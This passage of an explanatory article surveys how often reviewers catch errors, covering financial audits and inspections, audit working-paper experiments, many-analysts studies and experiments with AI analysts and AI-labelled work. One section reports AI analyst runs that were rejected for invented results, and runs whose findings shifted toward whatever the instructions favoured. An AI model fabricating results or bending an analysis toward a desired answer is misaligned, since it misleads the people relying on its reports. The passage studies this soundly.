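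Selective checking could also free time to check the specification, which double programming does not test. Zheng recommends that the validation programmer study the protocol and analysis plan independently. In the blood pressure example, a validation programmer who read the protocol could have noticed that the number there was 8.

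## Financial audits and the accounts corrected after them

Publicly traded companies must have an outside accounting firm audit their annual accounts. This is the most heavily regulated review of numerical work. Auditors are paid professionals, investors can sue them, and inspectors check some of their audits, but nobody knows what share of the errors in company accounts auditors catch.

### What an audit promises

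A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an auditor gathers evidence on whether the accounts are right. The auditor may count the stock in a warehouse, ask customers to confirm what they owe, or trace a recorded sale back to its invoice. At many US companies, the auditor also gives an opinion on internal controls, which are the company's own procedures for preventing and catching errors.

Auditors can't examine every transaction, so they test samples. Suppose a company issued 10,000 invoices and 5% of them are wrong. A random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong invoice, so finding none is good evidence that the error rate is below 5%. But if only 1% are wrong, which is still 100 invoices, there is a 55% chance that the sample includes none of them.

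Auditors look for material errors, meaning those that could change the decisions of someone relying on the accounts. A missing $2,000 invoice would not matter to investors in a company with a billion dollars in profit, although the company's accountant would agree that it was an error. An auditor can therefore be right to approve accounts that contain many small errors.

An auditor promises only "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence that the accounts contain no material error. Audit risk is the chance that the accounts are materially wrong and the auditor approves them anyway. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) note in *The State of Audit Quality* that auditing standards generally call for a "low" or "acceptable" risk without setting a number, and that 5% is a common rule of thumb. To plan their tests, auditors break audit risk into parts, including the chance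 that the company's controls miss an error and the chance that the auditor's own procedures miss it too (Bonner, 1990).

An auditor can achieve a 5% audit risk while detecting fewer than 95% of material errors, because audit risk also depends on how likely the accounts are to contain one. If that likelihood is 20% before the audit, an auditor who misses a quarter of such errors has an audit risk of 5%. If it is 5%, an auditor who detects no errors has the same audit risk.

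### Audits without enough evidence

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Its inspectors read the auditor's files for selected parts of an audit. If they conclude that the auditor did not have enough evidence to support its opinion, they list the audit in Part I.A of their report.

The latest reports, from August 2026, cover inspections in 2025. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) gives a combined deficiency rate of 8% for the four largest firms: 5% each for Deloitte and Ernst & Young, 9% for PwC and 13% for KPMG. The rates for the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, were 34% and 33%. Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB found such deficiencies in 46% of audits in 2023 and 39% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection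 Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025).

Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) grades audits by how much they need to improve. Its *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* covers 116 audits, of which 21% needed more than limited improvements, the same share as a year earlier. That share was 17% at the six largest firms and 54% at smaller firms, though inspectors looked at only 13 audits by the smaller firms. Three of the 116 audits needed significant improvements, down from ten a year earlier.

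| Inspection year (UK years start in the year shown) | US, four largest firms: not enough evidence | UK, six largest firms: more than limited improvements needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 16% | 26% |
| 2022 | 26% | 24% |
| 2023 | 26% | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% | 14% |
| 2025 | 8% | 17% |

The two columns use different standards, so they don't show which country has better audits, and neither shows how often the accounts were wrong. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) lists three deficient audits out of 64. In one of them, Deloitte had tested too small a sample of a business unit's revenue. None of the three led the company to correct its accounts. PCAOB inspectors often can't tell whether accounts are wrong, because they see the auditor's files and the company's public statements but not its books. An auditor can also follow every rule and miss an error that wasn't in the sample.

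Doxey and colleagues argue that auditors' opinions are very accurate, even though the PCAOB's chair called the 46% rate "unacceptably high". Both can be right, because if most companies' accounts are sound before the audit, an auditor who gathers too little evidence will usually still reach the correct opinion.

Inspectors choose many audits because they are risky, which could make the rates higher than those for all audits. They chose 48 of Deloitte's 64 audits for risk and 12 at random. But the effect may be small. In 2023, inspectors found deficiencies in 9 of the 42 Deloitte audits chosen for risk and 3 of the other 14, which is 21% of each group. The FRC included a sample of lower-risk audits at the six largest British firms and found no significant difference in quality. These samples are small, though, and all of Deloitte's deficient audits in 2024 and 2025 came from the group chosen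 for risk.

George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, is sceptical of the sudden fall in the American rate in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). He calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17% in 2025. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024, and then to 5%. Kramer had the AI model Claude calculate the probability that the four firms' combined improvement was luck, and checked the answer, 1 in 14,000, himself. The calculation assumes that inspectors chose comparable audits in both years, but the PCAOB warns that its selection changes from year to year.

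Kramer suspects that the PCAOB has become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. The PCAOB had published a staff study of the previous year's smaller improvement but did not explain this one. Kramer thinks the board may have removed findings after firms objected to them, but admits that this is speculation because the process is confidential. Inspectors were still finding deficiencies at high rates at BDO and Grant Thornton, which could mean that the four largest firms really improved or that the PCAOB went easier on them.

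### Restatements

When a company discovers errors in its published accounts, it issues a restatement to correct them. Ideagen's *Financial restatements report* counts 391 restatements in 2025, down from 477 in 2024 and the second-lowest number in 20 years. About 27% of them involved problems with debt and equity, such as recording a security as one when it should have been the other. Another 14% involved revenue recognition, which concerns when a company may record a sale.

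Accountants distinguish "Big R" restatements, in which a company has to reissue old accounts because they contained a material error, from "little r" restatements, in which it corrects a smaller error in its next accounts. PCAOB's *Financial Restatements and Auditor Turnover* (2025) reports that about 3% of companies a year made Big R restatements from 2005 to 2024. This figure excludes errors that nobody found, and like any count of errors that reviewers missed, it doesn't measure what share they catch.

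Some researchers have instead counted the errors that auditors caught. *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors* reviews studies that took these errors from auditors' working papers, the files in which auditors document their tests. Adding the caught errors to those corrected in restatements, for the same companies, would still give only a minimum for the total number of errors.

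The number of restatements also depends on where people look. In 2021, special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs), which are shell companies that raise money to buy a private business, issued over 1,000. That year the SEC's staff had issued a statement on how SPACs should account for warrants, which give investors the right to buy shares later. Many SPACs had made the same mistake in accounting for them, and their auditors had accepted it. In 2025 SPACs issued 13 restatements.

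A new auditor may find errors that the old one missed. The PCAOB's staff found that 29% of companies with a Big R restatement had changed auditor in the year before, compared with 11% of all companies. These figures imply that about 8% of companies that had recently changed auditor issued a Big R restatement, compared with 2.4% of the rest. Some of the difference may arise because companies with accounting problems are more likely to lose or dismiss their auditor. But one would also expect a difference if a second reviewer finds errors that the first overlooked.

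### Frauds that external auditors find first

Every two years the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) asks its members about frauds they have investigated in which people stole from or deceived their own employers. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. External auditors were the first to detect about 2% of them, while tips, mostly from employees, exposed 43% and the organisations' own internal auditors 15%. (A table of losses in the same survey lists 37 cases found by external auditors out of 1,044, or 3.5%. It may cover only some of the cases, but the share is small either way.)

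Most of these organisations (83%) had external audits of their accounts. But the 2% understates how well auditors do the job they are hired for. Financial statement fraud, the deliberate misstatement of accounts, occurred in 6% of cases, while theft and other misuse of assets occurred in 90%. The median loss across all cases was $104,000, too little to be material at a large company. The frauds that external auditors found had a median loss more than three times as high.

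The typical fraud also lasted 12 months, so an employee or manager could often report it before the auditors examined the relevant accounts. If a colleague reports a theft in March, it isn't counted as detected by the auditor, even if the auditor would have found it in December. The survey leaves out frauds that nobody discovered and frauds that people didn't attempt because they expected an audit. The 2% is therefore a share of detected frauds, and a poor estimate of an auditor's chance of detecting a fraud.

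### Planted errors in audit files

Junior auditors do most of the detailed testing in an audit and record it in working papers, which more senior colleagues then review. *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator* (Gold, Gronewold and Salterio, 2010) summarises experiments with planted errors, in which reviewers rarely find more than 50% of them, even in highly simplified exercises. That is a little below the average for people inspecting spreadsheets and well above the rate for journal referees.

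Reviewers catch more errors when the material is familiar. In a 2002 experiment by Owhoso and colleagues, auditors who specialised in an industry found 75% of the errors common in that industry. But overall detection rates in the experiment, which was more realistic than most, were below 50%.

A reviewer's rank also affects which errors they catch. Managers are better than senior auditors, who rank below them, at finding conceptual errors, which are mistakes of judgement such as failing to do more work when a test result calls for it. Managers are worse at finding mechanical errors, which are miscopied numbers or wrong calculations like the faulty division in JPMorgan's risk model. Harding and Trotman found in 1999 that the most junior auditors were even better than senior auditors at finding mechanical errors.

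Bamber and Ramsay (1997) found in *An Investigation of the Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review* that reviews were less accurate when each rank looked only for the errors it was good at finding, as professional guidance once recommended. In a later experiment, summarised in their *Workpaper Reviews* (2001), 35 managers and 39 seniors from one firm reviewed invented working papers. Those who looked for only one kind of error took longer and made more mistakes than those who looked for everything. Porter and Votta's software inspectors did better when each concentrated on one kind of error, but they also had a set procedure to follow, which may explain the difference.

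Reviewers can catch more errors when they know the person whose work they are checking. Asare and McDaniel (1996), in *The effects of familiarity with the preparer and task complexity*, found that reviewers redid more of an unfamiliar colleague's work but were no better at spotting items the colleague had misclassified. On complex tasks, reviewers who knew the preparer found more of the wrong conclusions. *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (2005) found that reviewers also tend to overestimate how reliable their judgements are.

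These detection rates apply to errors in the auditors' own work, not to errors in the company's accounts. If a junior auditor never tests an invoice, a colleague reading the file will not see that the invoice is wrong. But if reviewers miss half the mistakes in working papers, it is not surprising that inspectors later find audits without enough evidence.

### What liability and inspection add

Auditors have stronger reasons to be careful than unpaid journal referees do, and they seem to do better work when they know that someone will review it. Gold and colleagues cite several studies that found this. Detection rates leave out this benefit because they do not count errors that people avoid making. *The Effect of Off-Site Audit Work on the Judgment Quality* (Carrasco, 2016) reports an experiment in which accounting students playing junior auditors found more planted errors when a high-ranking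 auditor was in the room.

It is harder to tell how much official inspections add. The PCAOB has no deficiency rates from before it began inspecting, and its staff's restatement figures start in 2005, after inspections had begun, so neither allows a before-and-after comparison. Later deficiency rates don't help much either. The rate for the four largest American firms rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022, then fell to 8% in 2024. Audit quality is unlikely to have changed that much in four years, so some of the movement probably comes from how inspectors select and judge audits.

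British results are better at the largest firms, which the FRC has inspected for longer and more often, but those firms also have more money and experience. The smaller firms do much better when professional bodies inspect their audits of private companies, charities and pension schemes. These bodies rated 92% of the audits good or generally acceptable. The FRC suggests this may be partly because those audits are smaller and simpler.

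Auditors work to deadlines, even though they are paid and liable for their work. *Audit Engagement Review* treats mistakes in published audit reports as a sign of weak internal review. It finds more of them when auditors were short of time and fewer for important clients. Companies whose audit reports contained mistakes were also more likely to correct their accounts later. When the FRC looked at why firms' audits had fallen short, the common reasons included relying too much on the previous year's work and bringing in senior reviewers too late to challenge it.

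Fear of punishment can keep auditors from reporting errors. Gold and colleagues asked more than 190 auditors at German firms to imagine finding an error in working papers that had already passed review. The error suggested that the client's accounts were materially wrong, and there was still time to fix them. When the imagined office blamed people for mistakes, auditors were less willing to report a colleague's error than their own. This difference disappeared when the office treated mistakes as something to learn from. The office's attitude to mistakes affected auditors' willingness to report mechanical errors but not conceptual ones.

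## Many analysts, one dataset

In a many-analysts study, researchers give separate teams the same data and the same question, then compare their answers. The teams get no specification, so each decides which records to drop, what to measure and which statistical model to use. Their answers can differ widely even when every team's work is sound, whereas if two programmers work from the same specification and get different results, usually at least one of them has made a mistake. Differences between sound analyses are a problem for reviewers, who normally see only one analysis.

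### Red cards and skin tone

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same dataset and asked whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The median odds ratio was 1.31, meaning that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for dark-skinned players. The estimates ranged from 0.89 (11% lower odds) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds). Twenty teams found that dark-skinned players were significantly more likely to get red cards, and nine found no significant difference.

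The split of 20 to nine may make the teams look more divided than they were, because two teams can find almost the same odds ratio and yet one result can be statistically significant and the other not. The range of estimates is better evidence that the teams disagreed, although each end of the range depends on a single team.

The teams used 21 different combinations of covariates, the other variables that an analyst adjusts for. Graph Paper Diaries' *5 things about the many analysts one data set paper* (2018) describes one dispute that arose when the teams looked at each other's work. A researcher noticed that the teams with non-significant results were those that had adjusted for a player's league and club. But the dataset gave only the league and club at the time of data collection, and many players would have moved during their careers. The analysts debated whether the adjustment was defensible.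 A referee who read only one of these analyses would probably not have questioned it.

This spread remained after a kind of peer review. Each team commented on the other teams' methods without seeing their results and could then change its own methods before reporting final estimates, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*.

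### Six questions about a futures market

Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Standard Errors*, ran a much larger study with 164 teams of one or two finance researchers. The teams analysed 720 million trades made between 2002 and 2018 in futures contracts on an index of large European companies. They tested six hypotheses, each stating that a feature of the market had not changed over time, by estimating that feature's average yearly percentage change. The features included market efficiency, meaning how closely prices resemble a random walk, and the share of trading volume that came from clients rather than exchange members trading for themselves.

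A few estimates were absurd, including one team's that market efficiency had risen by 74,491% a year. Menkveld and colleagues therefore measured the spread by the interquartile range, the width of the band that contains the middle half of the estimates. For market efficiency, the median estimate was −1.1% a year and the interquartile range was 6.7 percentage points. A single team repeating its analysis on fresh samples would typically get a spread of about 3.4 points from chance alone.

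Much of the disagreement came from a few decisions. To measure efficiency, many teams compared price movements over short and long periods. Analyses that compared seconds with minutes nearly always showed a decline in efficiency, while about half of those that compared days with months showed an increase. Teams may not have realized they were making some of the other choices. When asked afterwards whether the percentage change is positive or negative if a negative number becomes more negative, 21% of the teams chose positive and 79% chose negative.

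The teams then had three opportunities to revise their estimates. They first received comments from two outside reviewers, most of whom were senior academics. Next they saw the five papers that reviewers had rated highest, with the authors' names removed. Finally, they gave estimates without having to supply code for them, so a team could adopt a result it thought better than its own. The spread narrowed considerably over the whole process:

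| Spread, averaged over the six hypotheses | Before feedback | At the end | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle half of estimates | 7.2 points | 3.8 points | 47% |
| Middle 80% of estimates | 56.3 points | 17.9 points | 68% |

The cause of the narrowing is less clear. The first measure seems to have fallen fairly evenly across the three rounds, but the changes in single rounds were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. More than half of the fall in the second measure seems to have come after the reviewers' comments, which suggests that reviewers helped most with extreme estimates. But every team received the same feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the work again. Teams that had seen the five best papers could also have moved towards them without knowing whether those papers were right.

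The teams underestimated how much they would disagree. Menkveld and colleagues offered prizes for predicting the standard deviation of the estimates, and the average prediction was 72% too low. Most teams' predictions were too low for five of the six hypotheses even without the most extreme estimates.

### A hundred published studies

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) cites similar studies in which teams reached conflicting conclusions from the same brain scans or the same data on immigration policy. Ecologists have also reached conflicting conclusions from the same data on nestling birds and eucalyptus seedlings. But these projects could overstate how much analysts disagree if their organisers chose questions that were likely to divide them.

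Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, avoided this problem by randomly sampling 100 studies published from 2009 to 2018. They recruited 457 analysts and had at least five of them test one claim from each study using the original data, which produced 504 reanalyses.

Cohen's d expresses an effect in standard deviations. Of the 396 reanalyses that could be compared with the original on this measure, 34% gave an effect within 0.05 of the original, and 57% gave one within 0.20. The 0.05 limit is strict. In an experiment with two groups of 100 people, d has a standard error of about 0.14, so many of the results outside that limit differed from the original by an amount that few readers would care about.

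Analysts agreed more often about the conclusion. In 74% of the 504 reanalyses they reached the same conclusion as the original authors, in 24% they found no effect or an inconclusive result, and in 2% they found the opposite effect. (A press release from the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, *Same Data, Different Results* (2026), says that the analysts' conclusions were "completely different" from the original ones. Further down, it says that most reanalyses confirmed the original studies' main assumptions.)

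Every analyst agreed with the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims. If each reanalysis independently had a 74% chance of agreeing, all five would agree for only about 22 claims. Some claims are therefore more sensitive to the analyst's choices than others. All the analysts agreed with the original conclusion for nearly half of the claims from experiments but fewer than a third of those from observational studies, in which researchers usually have more variables to adjust for.

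The reanalyses also tended to give smaller effects, with a median of 0.35 compared with 0.43 in the original papers. Aczel and colleagues suggest that the original authors may have favoured large effects, or that the new analysts may have favoured small ones. Journals' preference for significant results could also contribute, since every claim in the sample was based on one.

The study may understate how much analysts would disagree in ordinary work. The analysts could read the original paper, so its method may have influenced theirs. The researchers also excluded papers whose results they had tried and failed to reproduce, which probably removed some papers with errors.

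### Separating choices from mistakes

A reviewer cannot detect this kind of disagreement by looking for errors in one analysis, because two sound analyses can reach different conclusions. A paper from one of the 20 soccer teams that found a significant difference may have correct data, code and numbers. The reviewer may question the covariates, but someone has to rerun the analysis with different ones to learn whether the result depends on them.

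That argument depends on how much of the spread comes from defensible choices. If most of it came from bad work, experts who rated the analyses should have given low marks to those with unusual results. In the soccer study, peer ratings, expertise and prior beliefs did not explain the differences between teams. Aczel and colleagues had other researchers judge the reanalyses. Those rated medium quality agreed with the original conclusions somewhat more often than those rated high quality, although this may be chance.

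The finance study suggests the opposite. Menkveld and colleagues report that an increase of one standard deviation in a paper's peer rating was associated with a spread about a third narrower. But an earlier version of the paper, by Menkveld, Schertler and Theissen (2021) and their co-authors, reported only a weak relationship between ratings and spread. The answer depended on the researchers' defensible choice, between versions, to switch to methods that are less sensitive to extreme estimates.

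Ratings are also a poor test for coding errors. The raters in Aczel and colleagues' study read descriptions of the methods and results but did not check whether the code matched them. Researchers who re-ran 110 published papers found coding errors in about a quarter, so some of the 504 reanalyses very likely contained them too. There is some indirect evidence on this from the finance study, in which an outside agency tried to reproduce each team's results from its code. The spread in results was about a quarter narrower for each standard deviation increase in the agency's reproducibility score.

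Some of the finance estimates are plainly wrong. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), who reused the teams' results in *AI “Errors”*, list the lowest estimate of the annual change in the clients' share of trading as −117.5%, which is impossible because a share can't fall by more than 100%.

Other cases are harder to classify because each decision looks reasonable on its own. Using daily data is reasonable, and so is measuring a trend by averaging percentage changes, but together they can produce nonsense. Something that doubles one day and halves the next has not changed, but its average daily change is +25%, or 6,250% over a year of 250 trading days. In an example from Menkveld and colleagues, this kind of calculation produced a median change of −23,000% a year from daily data and −4.56% from yearly data. Most authors would withdraw the first figure once they saw the second, so the combination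 is best treated as an error.

(The accepted version of their paper explains the problem with an inequality that supposedly holds when the daily changes are independent. It says that the expected value of a product is larger than the product of the expected values. For independent quantities the two are equal, so a paper with more than 300 authors also contains an error that they and the referees missed.)

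Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, argue instead that the soccer results varied because the question was vague, so the analysis teams were estimating different things. When they reanalysed the data with a clear question and a precise definition of the quantity to estimate, the results varied only within a narrow range. On this view, much of the disagreement is avoidable, and a referee can help without running any code by asking authors exactly what they mean to estimate.

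Menkveld and colleagues anticipated this objection and included a precise hypothesis. Each trade record showed whether a client was involved, so estimating the trend in clients' share of trading was close to simple arithmetic. The middle half of the estimates still spanned 1.2 points around a median of −3.3%. That was much less than the 6.7 points for market efficiency, so vagueness probably explains much of the disagreement but not all of it.

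### Repeating the finance study with AI

Huang and colleagues gave the six finance hypotheses to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, and collected results from 158 separate runs. The model received the human teams' instructions and a description of the data, but not the trades themselves, which were confidential. It wrote code, which the researchers' system ran locally, and revised any code that failed.

| Yearly change in | Middle half: humans | Middle half: AI | Middle 80%: humans | Middle 80%: AI | Median: humans | Median: AI |
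|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 6.7 | 4.2 | 27.3 | 7.5 | −1.1% | −0.2% |
| Trading costs | 7.5 | 8.4 | 28.4 | 25.7 | 0.0% | −0.2% |
| Clients' share of trading | 1.2 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.1 | −3.3% | −3.7% |
| Clients' trading costs | 5.9 | 5.9 | 27.1 | 16.2 | 0.1% | −0.8% |
| Share of clients' trades made by market order | 0.8 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 120.2 | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Clients' trading revenue | 21.4 | 4.5 | 248.5 | 11.5 | 0.0% | 1.0% |

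(The spreads are in percentage points. "Trading costs" are realised bid-ask spreads, and a market order is an order to trade at once at the best available price.)

The table only partly supports Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the AI estimates were markedly less spread out and, on complex questions, centred on different values. The middle 80% of estimates was narrower for AI than for humans on five of the six hypotheses, so the AI runs produced fewer extreme estimates, but the middle half was narrower on only three. The AI and human medians differed by at most one percentage point, which is small compared with the human spread on the complex questions.

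Their conclusion rests more on a second comparison, in which they replaced each analysis's result with that of the most similar analysis in a standard set. This removes the effect of unusual details and of many coding errors. The middle half of the AI estimates then spanned a narrower range than the middle half of the human estimates for all six hypotheses. For market efficiency, the median was +3.5% for AI and −4.8% for humans, so the typical AI and human analyses showed trends in opposite directions.

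The main reason was the statistical model. All 158 AI runs fitted a trend line to the market efficiency measure, while only 36% of human teams did something similar and 58% averaged percentage changes. About a third of the human teams treated outliers and about a quarter left out the start and end of the trading day, but no AI run did either. Because the runs came from one model and made the same choices, their agreement is weak evidence that they were right. Three other OpenAI models made similar choices.

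The "AI errors" in the paper's title are any differences from the human results. Huang and colleagues do not claim that the human results were right, and one difference favours the AI. The AI did not average daily percentage changes, so it avoided the enormous negative trends that some human choices produced. Menkveld calls this a "benevolent" error in *AI “Errors”*, a short post on the paper.

Some of the AI runs probably also contained calculation mistakes. A tenth of them reported that the share of clients' trades made by market order had grown by at least 120% a year. A share can't exceed 100%, so it could not have grown that fast for 17 years. When Huang and colleagues replaced these results with those of the matching standard analyses, nearly all the spread disappeared and the median became −0.5%. A reviewer could have caught the mistakes just by checking whether the reported growth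 was possible.

### Screening AI analyses for errors

Bertran and colleagues tried to remove bad analyses before measuring the spread. They ran AI analysts nearly 5,000 times on three datasets, including the soccer data, using four models that newer ones have since replaced. The instructions specified exactly which quantity to estimate, as Auspurg and Brüderl recommend. Another AI model then read the full record of each run and rejected those with serious faults, such as invented results, leaving 67% of the runs.

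The runs that passed the AI auditor's check still gave different answers on whether people who watch more television news have a tighter link between their ideology and their policy positions, with estimates ranging from negative to positive. This suggests that neither a precise question nor a check for obvious mistakes eliminates the spread, though the auditor may have missed subtler errors.

Bertran and colleagues created some of the disagreement deliberately. Their instructions described the hypothesis as implausible in some runs and asked for a search for analyses that supported it in others. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, under the instructions that pushed hardest for support than under the most sceptical ones. The instructions still affected the results among runs that passed the audit. A reviewer who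 saw only a finished analysis could easily miss this influence, because an analysis chosen for its result can be technically sound.

### What AI peer review did to the spread

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, added rounds of feedback like those in the human finance study. They had 150 AI agents, all using Anthropic's Claude models, test six hypotheses about an American exchange-traded fund. The data and most of the hypotheses differed from those in the human study, so the spread of results can't be compared directly. The experiment took about 25 hours and cost $1,558, whereas the human study took about 27 years of researchers' time.

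The agents disagreed mainly because they measured different things. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it rose about 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell about 4.6% a year. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half of the estimates covered no more than 0.25 points. Both measures are correct, so a reviewer who checked the calculations would have approved both answers.

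The choices also depended on the model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents using Claude Sonnet chose one kind of measure, and all of those using Claude Opus chose another. Gao and Xiao also gave the task to 35 agents using OpenAI models, and 34 of them measured volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. Running several different models would therefore show more about how far a result depends on the analyst's choices than running one model many times.

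Each agent then received a written review from another AI and could revise its work. The agents responded to the reviews, and 42% of them changed what they measured. But the spread of estimates barely changed for any of the six hypotheses, and more estimates moved away from the median (36%) than towards it (28%).

Next, the agents saw the five highest-rated reports. Among agents that converged on the same kind of measure, the spread fell by 80% to 99%, but Gao and Xiao attribute this mostly to imitation. For trading volume, 87% of agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. If the agents had found a good reason to prefer one measure, they would have switched mostly in one direction.

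The 47% reduction in spread among human teams includes the rounds in which teams saw the best papers and could adopt other teams' results, so it doesn't show that human review halves the spread while AI review does nothing. The reviewers' comments alone may account for only about a third of the reduction, and that part could be due to chance. Human teams may have imitated each other too. The experiments also give no reason to think that a good reviewer should always narrow the spread. If two measures are equally defensible, an honest review may leave both analysts' choices unchanged.

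AI reviewers did catch errors when the method was already chosen. Gao and Xiao built a second system in which one AI lists the choices an analyst could have made in a published paper, another rejects the invalid ones, and a third writes code to run the remaining combinations. A separate AI checks that code. Across ten papers, this checker recorded five faults serious enough to make the results untrustworthy and about 40 other major problems, though these counts don't show what share of the errors it caught. In one case, the code ran an invalid procedure that was labelled as a standard test and would have produced plausible numbers.

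Unlike a single analysis, this system also shows a reviewer how often the result would change under other valid analyses. The share of valid analyses that supported a paper's published finding ranged from none to 78%. The standard for support was strict, since an analysis had to find an effect in the same direction that remained significant under a statistical test the AI had selected in advance. The ten papers were not a random sample, so these figures do not show how fragile published research is generally. The median cost was $56 per paper.

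## Whether reviewers treat work labelled as AI-made differently

A reviewer who knows that AI produced an analysis may trust the software and check less carefully, or distrust it and check more carefully. In experiments, this knowledge has had small and inconsistent effects on how well people catch errors. The experiments used program code or school marks, not data analyses, so they are only indirect evidence of how people check AI analyses.

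### How a label experiment works

Comparing the share of errors that reviewers catch in human and AI code can't show whether they check AI code less carefully, because AI tools and human programmers tend to make different mistakes. If reviewers caught 60% of the errors in human code and 40% of those in AI code, they might have been less careful with the AI code, or its errors might have been harder to find.

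A label experiment can test whether reviewers check work differently when they believe AI made it. Researchers give all the reviewers the same piece of work, but tell a randomly chosen group that AI made it and the rest that a person did. Both groups see the same errors, so any difference in how many they find comes from the label or from chance.

Such an experiment can't show whether real AI work is harder to check. Reviewers could treat an AI analysis the same way as a colleague's and still miss more errors in it, if its errors look more plausible.

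### Experiments that measured whether people caught or corrected errors

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to check a mark of 5 out of 10 that was always wrong. Each teacher saw one student's exercise and a list showing which of its five answers were correct. The mark was too harsh for exercises with four correct answers, which deserved 8, and too lenient for those with one, which deserved 2. The researchers randomly told each teacher that the mark came from either a colleague or an automated grading system, and asked what mark the teacher would give.

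The outcome was the gap between the teacher's mark and the fair mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of three points.

| | Mark too harsh | Mark too lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Fair mark | 8 | 2 |
| Average gap, human label | 1.38 | 1.93 |
| Average gap, AI label | 1.58 | 1.81 |
| Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

For harsh marks, the gap that remained was 22% larger under the AI label than under the human label, after adjusting for the teachers' age, subject, county and other characteristics. The unadjusted averages differ by 14%. The effect is modest either way, since on average about half of the original three-point gap remained under both labels, and the AI label added at most about 0.3 points.

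The label made no detectable difference for lenient marks, although the interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. But when Goulas and colleagues analysed all the teachers together, the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks.

It isn't clear why teachers deferred to the AI only when it was harsh. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as competent and responsible. But they also report that teachers rated the human grader as more able in both situations, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their own marks, so the ratings may partly reflect that choice. The effect seemed larger among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or were confident with technology, but these differences are uncertain.

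The list of correct answers made the fair mark easy to work out, so this experiment tested whether teachers would overrule a wrong mark more than whether they could spot one. Someone reviewing a data analysis would first have to find the error. Because every mark was wrong, the experiment can't show whether teachers would also have been less likely to change a correct mark from the AI, which would be a benefit of deferring to it.

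In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked 385 developers to review a change to a program, including a suggested revision that they could accept or reject. Some revisions were correct and others were wrong. A label credited the revision to a person or to AI, and the code was simple or complex. The label had no statistically supported effect on how often developers accepted wrong revisions or rejected correct ones. Developers accepted more of the wrong revisions when the code was complex, and there was no sign that this depended on the label.

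If about half of the developers saw each label, a difference of less than roughly 10 percentage points in how often they accepted wrong revisions would be hard to distinguish from chance in an experiment of this size. The result makes a large effect unlikely, but it doesn't rule out one as small as the effect on the Greek teachers.

In an earlier experiment, people did better when they knew that AI had written the code. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) recruited 28 people at a university, most of them students, to check and repair three Java programs. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, had written parts of the programs from instructions that the researchers had worded to produce typical errors. In a program for managing a zoo, for example, the code for a lion contained an instruction to set the animal's feathers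 instead of its fur.

The researchers told half the participants where the code came from. This group found and repaired errors more successfully, but also searched more, used Copilot more often and reported a heavier mental workload.

The study had only 14 people in each group, and 12 of the 28 had just finished an introductory Java course. The comparison group was told nothing about the code's origin and often didn't realise that AI wrote it. The result therefore shows the benefit of knowing that AI wrote the code, but not that people check AI code better than code they believe a colleague wrote. The participants could also edit the code and use Copilot while they worked, so extra effort could help them in ways it couldn't help teachers reading a short exercise.

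### Experiments that measured attention, opinion or preference

Other experiments with labels recorded how long people looked at the work, what they thought of it or which version they preferred. These outcomes may affect how many errors people catch, but they don't measure that number.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as written by a fictional AI tool. Each passage had the label for some participants but not others.

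Participants spent longer looking at a passage when it had the AI label. The difference was negligible for short, simple passages but reached about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a complex passage of 25 lines. The researchers measured thoroughness by how far participants' eyes jumped between points, because people who read line by line make shorter jumps. The label did not change this distance. Many participants said they had checked the AI-labelled passages more thoroughly, but their eye movements showed only that they had spent more time on them.

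Suspicion may not explain all of that time. The label included the instruction that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants said they used it in their review. Some went back and forth between the two to check whether the code followed the instruction.

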